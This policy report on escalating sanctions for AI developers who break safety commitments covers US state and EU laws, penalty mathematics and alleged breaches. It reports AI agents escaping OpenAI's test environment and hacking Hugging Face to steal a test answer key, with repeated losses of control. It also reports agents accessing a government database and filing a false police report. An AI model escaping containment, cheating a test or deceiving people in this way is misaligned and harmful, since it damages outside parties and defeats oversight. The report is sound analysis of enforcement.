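# Escalating sanctions for AI developers who repeatedly breach safety commitments

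## What AI developers have promised and what a breach costs them

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish promises about how they will keep those systems from causing serious harm. They promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to guard it against theft, to report accidents, and sometimes to hold a model back. These public promises are safety commitments, whether voluntary or required by law. A breach is a company's failure to do what a commitment or law requires. It remains alleged until a regulator or court finds that it occurred or the company admits it.

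Until 2026, a developer that broke a safety promise risked little beyond bad publicity. Laws now in force in California and the European Union allow sanctions, meaning any penalty that someone imposes for a breach, from a public warning to a fine to a ban on release. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws. All of these laws apply to frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable general AI models. The US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations in training. The laws only partly specify what should happen when one of these companies repeatedly breaches its commitments, and the answer depends first on what the companies have promised.

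### Safety frameworks

Most of the promises that matter for enforcement are in a developer's safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted it that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares element by element.

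Under a typical framework, the developer names a danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would become seriously dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer tests its models at set times, usually before release and often during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must defend the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) more strongly against theft and add safeguards against misuse. If those protections are not ready, it must hold back the release, and under some frameworks it must also stop developing the model.

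Not every framework includes all of these steps. All twelve companies describe safeguards for release, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the document. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to testing that brings out a model's full abilities, and weaker testing can make a model look safer than it is.

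How far a framework binds its author also depends on its verbs. Amazon writes that its team "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. xAI writes of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A regulator could find that Amazon had broken its sentence, provided the two could agree on what "appropriate" meant. It is hard to see how xAI could break its own. (xAI's thresholds are numerical scores on tests, so they would otherwise be among the easier ones to check.)

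### Promises without a penalty

AI developers made their first large set of shared promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments included no penalty for a breach and did not specify who would judge whether one had happened.

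At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies have signed since. METR had counted twelve published frameworks by the end of 2025, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one. The Seoul text includes no consequence for failing to publish one.

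The US federal government has kept to the same voluntary approach. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

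*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside computer systems. A separate internal team checks that those controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and makes sure problems get fixed.

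The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in early December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is softer. The White House announced that the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the same January date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

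The Accord also sets no penalty. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have missed a public deadline it agreed with the White House, which may well be embarrassing, but the text provides for no other consequence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump called the pact "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The signatories left room for the measures to become law later.

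A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise can still be punished under general law against unfair business practices if it misled the public about its safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a suit against OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged safety failures, cites that law and the law of public nuisance. But a prosecutor who takes this route has to fit the broken promise into a statute written for other purposes, whereas the newer laws make the promise itself enforceable.

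### Laws that attach a penalty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026. It follows the report of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53's full duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have passed the 10^26-operation training threshold and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

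Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that describes how it sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, secures its model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. California lets the company decide the content of the framework, then holds the company to it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence and keeps the power to check.

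If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith.

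Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. Smaller companies above the computing threshold must also provide transparency and incident reports, but the section sets no fine for them.

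The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, lists concessions the bill's backers made to meet opposition. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The remaining provisions rely heavily on companies' own statements. Because California enforces what a company wrote, the company can also lower its legal exposure by writing less, or by writing "may" instead of "will".

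New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, punishes the same four failures and is the first of these laws to set a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Legislators originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

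California's section raises the maximum penalty from $1 million to $3 million for a "subsequent" violation but does not define the term. A court would have to decide whether the attorney general must have won the first case before the second breach counts, or whether two breaches in one lawsuit are enough. The section has no look-back window, the period within which earlier breaches count towards a harsher sanction, so on its wording a violation in 2027 could still raise the maximum in 2040. It also has no cure period, meaning time to fix a breach before a sanction applies. Nor does it have a rule for counting violations, so a company that skips a promised test on five models might have committed one violation or five.

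Illinois has enacted SB 315, which has the same two steps as New York's law and also requires outside audits from 2028, a kind of requirement that California's legislators dropped. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three are enforced through fines. To stop a release, an attorney general would have to rely on some other law, as California's attorney general does in seeking an injunction against OpenAI. Congress has pending bills on frontier AI but has not passed a comparable statute.

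The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and Stan (2026) summarised those powers the next day in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

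The Commission can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can gain access to the model and evaluate it. It can then require the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine, so a company that hides evidence of another breach can still be fined. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets a fine, but the Act does not raise the maximum for a model provider's second offence.

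| Law | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Does repetition raise it? | Can the regulator stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | State attorney general, through the courts | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State attorney general, through the courts | $1 million for a first violation | Yes, to $3 million for each later one | No |
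| Illinois SB 315 (enacted; audits from 2028) | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation | Yes, to $3 million for each later one | No |
| EU AI Act (enforcement powers since August 2026) | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No higher ceiling, though duration counts | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

The gap between the American and European ceilings is wider than it looks in the table, because the state laws set fixed sums and the EU sets a share of revenue. For the smallest company that California fully covers, with revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the same fine is 0.01%, and New York's fine for a repeat violation is 0.03%. The European ceiling for that company is 3%, or $300 million.

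### Expected penalty

A maximum fine does not tell a company what a breach will probably cost it, since most breaches may never come to light. The usual measure is the expected penalty, the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the penalty:

expected penalty = p × F

Here p is the probability that a breach ends in a penalty, and F is the amount. Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping a round of testing that its framework promises, and p is 0.1. Under California's law, the expected fine for a single violation is at most 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000. For a repeat violation in New York, it is at most $300,000. A company that considered only the money would skip the test in both states, even if a penalty were certain, because the maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million are both less than $5 million. At p = 0.1, the fine alone would deter the company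 only if F exceeded $50 million. Europe's 3% fine would be enough for a company with $10 billion in turnover, because F would be $300 million.

The numbers are invented, but they show where a legislature can intervene. It can raise F by raising the ceiling or by changing how violations are counted. If a court treated the skipped testing as fifty violations, the California maximum would also reach $50 million. The legislature can also raise p, the chance that someone notices the breach, the attorney general decides to sue, and the court agrees. If the chances of those three steps are 50%, 40% and 50%, p is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, the one in ten used in the example.

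California's weak point is detecting breaches. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group was arguing against adopting SB 53 nationwide, so it had reason to stress the gaps, but the Carnegie report, much friendlier to the law, also concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. Illinois's audits, if they work, should raise p, the chance that a breach is detected, even if the fine stays the same.

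The formula leaves out the customers, staff or investors a company may lose when regulators catch it, and a very large developer may care more about those losses than about any fine in the table. It also leaves out reasons for keeping promises that have nothing to do with punishment. A ban on release has no fixed monetary value, because a month's delay might barely affect one developer but make another lose its lead over a competitor. Such a ban is a restricting sanction, which limits what a company may do instead of charging it money. Of the four laws, only the EU's provides for restricting sanctions.

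### Three ways to respond to repeated breaches

Regulators in other fields have dealt with repeat offenders for a long time, and they have organised their responses in broadly three ways.

A fixed threshold is a rule that requires a stated consequence after a stated number or kind of breaches, leaving the regulator no choice. For AI, such a rule might bar a company from releasing a new model for 90 days after a third proven breach within five years. How the rule works depends on which breaches count, how long they count for and who decides that one is proven. The best-known similar rules are three-strikes sentencing laws, which impose long prison terms after a third serious conviction. New York's higher maximum fine for later violations is not a fixed threshold, because the attorney general may decline to sue and the court may set a fine far below $3 million.

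Under graduated escalation, a regulator starts with mild measures and moves to harsher ones if breaches continue. Scholars of regulation depict this as an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the base, where most cases end. Warnings and fines come next, and rare, severe sanctions such as the loss of a licence are at the top. A developer that reported an incident late might receive a letter, then a public notice, then a fine, then a halt to its next release. The regulator decides when to escalate and can return to milder measures when the company improves. The EU's powers cover most of these steps, from requesting information to ordering withdrawal from the market, though the AI Act does not require the Commission to escalate one step at a time.

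Negotiated persuasion relies on advice, dialogue and agreed remedies, and keeps sanctions rare. A regulator who learned that a developer had skipped a promised test would ask why, agree on a date for running it, and later check that the company had done so. The regulator would consider earlier breaches, but they would not dictate the result. The White House Accord is close to a pure case because it has meetings and agreed dates but no sanctions. The EU's version keeps a sanction in reserve. Before requiring a company to act, the Commission can open a structured dialogue. If the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

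## The record of alleged breaches and official responses

Each of these approaches needs a record of breaches, but for frontier developers that record covers little more than a year and consists almost entirely of allegations. Many come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and publishes what it considers violations. No court or regulator has yet ruled that any episode in the record was a breach.

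Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, sorts the cases by whether a company ignored, evaded or changed its rules. More neutral terms are breaking, reinterpreting and rewriting. A company breaks a commitment when it acts against text that plainly covers the case, reinterprets one when it adopts a reading under which the promise did not apply, and rewrites one when it changes the text. The distinction matters in law because SB 53 holds a company to its framework as written, so a company that has already rewritten a promise is no longer bound by the original version.

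### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI was one of the companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. In February 2025 it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline the company had accepted. Much of xAI's wording leaves it free to do as it likes, but the August version contained one firm number. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty, xAI would not deploy it.

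One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a MASK score of 71.9%. The company explained that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls just under the limit only if it is a rate of lying.)

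This case is the closest in the record to a clear breach. The score was far above the limit, and xAI's explanation relied on an exception for coding models that is not part of the limit as Gallagher describes it. No regulator could have punished it as a breach of the framework, because SB 53 came into force four months later.

### OpenAI's high-risk coding model

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI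 had released the model without them.

Critics could draw on OpenAI's own safety report. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", and on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. In its defence, the company said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

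OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to subvert anyone. But OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that accompanied the release, so it settled the meaning of its promise when a stricter meaning would have worked against it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand, and that the company's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous, and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

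### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it the company promised to assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control), assign a risk tier from one to three in each, and take the precautions set for that tier.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had published no tiers for three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group alleged at least three violations of SB 53.

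OpenAI published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. The older evaluations therefore could not substitute for the missing tier in that category.

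This looks like the easiest of the SB 53 allegations to prove. The promise is specific, it is in the document OpenAI wrote for the law, and anyone can see the omission by reading the reports published with the models. OpenAI might still argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them, though it did not make that argument in its statements to Forlini.

### Google's Deep Think update

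Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which appears to be a material increase.

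When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When pressed, the company added that it had run further safety evaluations and that the results supported the launch. Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week and published a separate model card for it, a document describing the model and its tests. Gallagher takes this to suggest that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new, unannounced model for seven days.

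That is an inference from timing. If Google ran the extra evaluations, it may have kept the promise in its framework, and the remaining complaint is that nobody outside the company saw the results. That complaint would fall under a different part of SB 53. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* lists transparency reports among the law's requirements, separately from safety frameworks. A court would probably have to decide whether the update amounted to a new model.

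### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally promised that if a model reached a stated capability, the company would put a stated safeguard in place or pause. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before SB 53 took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding precautions attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the scaling policy, which the law did not cover. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of that policy, which dropped the core commitment to pause if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

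Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have had to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

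Nothing in this account is a breach of SB 53, which lets a company change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Some people see this flexibility as a merit, including the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to write the best standards into law. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules but doubts that the companies should either. She expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to pass.

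This is the most awkward case for escalating sanctions, because a schedule of penalties does not apply to a company that has not committed a first offence. OpenAI also keeps two documents, but it took on more legal risk than Anthropic did by putting a specific promise about risk tiers in the legally enforceable one.

### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the official response to OpenAI's conduct followed an attack by its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. In July 2026 hundreds of the agents got out of OpenAI's testing environment and spent about two and a half days attacking the platform. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general set out the known facts in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability without the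 filters it normally uses to stop models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answer key to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

At least one of the models was unreleased, so a sanction that only blocked releases would not have prevented the attack. The victim discovered the attack, which suggests that the chance of detection depends partly on whether the harm falls on someone able to notice it.

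The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents and demanded that it protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them in a controlled way. None of the fifteen states has a law on frontier developers. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy statutes, but they did not set a deadline or name a penalty for refusing to stop the tests.

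### California's route to a lawsuit

California had received a complaint under its AI statute months earlier. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, a representative of the attorney general said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The steps the office has announced since then concern the Hugging Face incident.

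The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of that incident around the end of August. He already had some leverage over the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, noted that he had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025 when he cleared its corporate restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety.

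At the end of September, Bonta served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The lawsuit against OpenAI came on 16 November, about four months after the attack and nine months after the first complaint under SB 53.

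In the suit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards during testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also alleges that the company violated its own internal policies. The state also cites OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI thereby admitted that these events happened, but not that it had broken a commitment or a law.

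*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation in the suit that OpenAI answered subpoenas in the investigation with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

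### What California is asking the court to do

The front page of the complaint lists only the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as legal grounds, not SB 53. Neither Barmann nor Johnson reports a claim under SB 53, and Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, a guide for compliance staff, treats the case as based on the older law and not on any AI statute. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

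The state seeks abatement (an order to end the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes this as court-ordered changes to the company's practices and financial penalties. The changes may matter more to OpenAI than the money. Barmann mentions monetary damages, but the title of the complaint refers to penalties, which are punishment paid to the state, not compensation for victims.

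Digital Compliance Bureau puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. If the court counted only 80 losses of control, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. If it counted every customer OpenAI misled, and there were a million, the total would be $2.5 billion. The total could therefore depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the rate.

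A victory for the state might therefore punish OpenAI heavily and still leave it with no recorded violation of SB 53.

### Other lawsuits

Barmann reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Eight more states, six of which had signed the August letter, sued separately on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children. The states cite the Hugging Face incident as further evidence, and Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents. The eight suits share lawyers and long passages of text, but they are in different courts, which could reach different findings about the same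 conduct.

Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a single lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other alleged incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The news reports cited in the complaint attribute the Australian case to an OpenAI agent and the Philadelphia case to an Anthropic model. This gives some support to OpenAI's argument that it is not the only developer with the problem, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI ignored warnings.

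### Europe's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, calls the office's approach before August very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the office now expects companies to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply.

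The office sent additional questions about safety duties to providers of models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most powerful general-purpose models. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing. Requests for information are not accusations, and Mätzler's account does not identify any company that the office suspects of a breach. The office can request information before anything has gone wrong, and a company that refuses to answer risks a fine. California, by contrast, issued its subpoena after an attack and now alleges in court that the answers were inadequate.

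### Which episodes could count as repeat breaches

Very little of this record would count towards a harsher penalty under the laws as written. The table gives critics' accounts of each developer's conduct.

| Episode | Type of alleged conduct | Could it be a violation of SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | Breaking | No, the law was not yet in force |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Reinterpreting | Yes, if a court rejects OpenAI's reading and finds that the Preparedness Framework was binding |
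| Google updates Deep Think (February 2026) | Reinterpreting | Unclear, since Google may have done the promised evaluations |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment (February 2026) | Rewriting | No, because the law allows a company to change its policy |
| OpenAI omits risk tiers (June to September 2026) | Breaking | Yes, possibly three times or more |
| OpenAI loses control of agents in testing (2026) | Breaking | Only if its legal framework promised controls that it failed to apply |

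OpenAI is the only company here that faces two separate sets of allegations under SB 53, and even these may not strictly count as a repeat offence. The February complaint concerns safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, while the September complaint concerns assessments under a framework that OpenAI published only in May. A court would have to decide which document bound the company in February, and a legislature writing an escalation rule would have to decide whether breaking two different promises counts as a repeat offence.

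In California the answer would not change the maximum penalty, which would remain $1 million per violation. Without penalty tiers, the attorney general could seek up to $3 million for the three releases, or up to $12 million if a court counted each of the four missing categories for each model as a separate violation.

New York's higher ceiling for later violations does not apply to conduct before 2027. If a company made the same three omissions in 2027 or later, the maximum penalty would depend on what counts as a "subsequent" violation. If any later violation counts, the maximum would be $7 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other two. If a violation counts only after a court has ruled on an earlier one, the company would probably face three first violations and a maximum of $3 million in total. OpenAI's three releases fell within about three months, so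 a court could hardly have ruled on the first before the third.

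## The case for fixed thresholds

California's attorney general has known of an alleged SB 53 violation since February 2026 and has announced no action. He may have good reasons, such as a weak case, but no law obliges him to act or to explain why he has not. Supporters of fixed thresholds want legislators to take that choice away. They expect officials who decide case by case to hesitate when a sanction is costly, give in to companies that lobby hard, and punish similar breaches differently.

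Campaigners against water pollution have applied this view. In *Mandatory Minimum Penalties*, a report for the advocacy group TexPIRG Education Fund, Coyne and Metzger (2004) argued that companies thought ignoring the law was worth the risk because underfunded agencies could not outlast them in court. In 1996–97, California officials took formal action on only 5% of violations of the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, and issued fines for only 1%. The California State Water Board acknowledged in *Water Code Violators Held Accountable Under Mandatory Minimum Penalty Law* that who was fined had depended on regulators' workloads and priorities, which "inevitably" led to uneven penalties.

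### Why a threat may need to be automatic

The theory behind this view comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that always picks the best policy for the current situation can still end up with a bad result. One of its examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. People would stay away if they were sure the government would never pay for dams and levees there. But they know that once houses are standing, the government will want to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would have left everyone better off.

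A regulator facing a breach is in much the same position. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer saves $5 million by skipping a promised test, with a one-in-ten chance that someone will detect and prove the breach. The sanction, a halt to the developer's next release, would cost the developer $200 million and the public $20 million, through legal fees and lost use of the model. The halt cannot undo the breach, so a regulator who looks only at the current situation sees a $20 million cost and no benefit, and accepts an apology. The developer foresees this and skips the test. If the halt is automatic, skipping the test saves the developer $5 million but carries an expected loss of $20 million, so it runs the test and the public never pays for a halt.

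The threat can deter the developer without being certain. If the developer believes the regulator will impose the halt in a proven case with probability q, the developer's expected loss is 0.1 × q × $200 million. That exceeds $5 million whenever q is above 0.25, so a regulator known to act in half of its proven cases would still deter this developer.

Kydland and Prescott express the problem as a missing term. Let S be the benefit to society, x₁ and x₂ what companies do in two successive periods, and π₂ the government's policy in the second. A government that waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that

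(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

This counts only what the policy does from then on. The best plan made in advance sets the same sum to zero with one more term added:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The factor ∂x₁/∂π₂ measures how much companies change their behaviour in the first period because of the policy they expect in the second, which in enforcement is deterrence. By the time the regulator decides, x₁ has already happened, so the term drops out of the calculation.

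Economists have since applied the argument beyond flood plains. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* extends it to prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound, where legislators have also set thresholds for capital. The argument is weaker for a regulator that will deal with the same companies for decades, because each sanction it carries out makes its next threat more believable. But an official who expects to leave office soon suffers the political damage from a halt and may never benefit from the added credibility.

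AI developers also used thresholds when they first wrote their own safety frameworks. Those thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas sanctions thresholds count a company's breaches, but the reason for setting them in advance is the same. Anthropic, for example, promised to pause before it knew what it would lose by pausing. But it kept the power to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold and the power to rewrite the promise, and it rewrote the promise in February 2026. A statute could take both powers away from the company.

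### The parts of a threshold rule

A threshold rule has to specify what counts as a violation, how far back to count violations, how many trigger the consequence, what the consequence is, and how a company gets back to a clean record. New York's higher maximum penalty for later violations leaves most of these open. New Jersey specified all five for water pollution in a 1990 law, and California did so in a 1999 law. Both laws apply to factories, sewage plants and other facilities whose permits limit how much of each pollutant they may discharge.

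| Part of the rule | California | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Exceeding a permit limit, or filing a monitoring report more than 30 days late. An excess is "serious" at 40% over the limit, or 20% for hazardous pollutants | Exceeding a permit limit, with the same definition of "serious", or leaving out or failing to file monitoring data |
| Look-back window | Any six consecutive months, for lesser violations | Any six-month period, for repeat violations |
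| Count | One if serious, four if lesser | One if serious. A facility becomes a "significant noncomplier" after serious violations in two months, any excess in four months, or missing reports in two months |
| Consequence | At least $3,000 per violation | At least $1,000 per serious violation, and at least $5,000 for one that makes or keeps the facility a significant noncomplier |
| Reset | Earlier violations drop out after six months | Earlier violations drop out after six months |

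The California Legislature's *AB 1727* (2010) reproduces the state's rule for lesser violations, which penalizes a facility that commits them "four or more times in any period of six consecutive months". A plant that slightly exceeds its limits in January, February and March pays nothing under this rule, but it pays $3,000 if it exceeds them again in June. If the fourth violation comes in late September instead, the first three no longer count.

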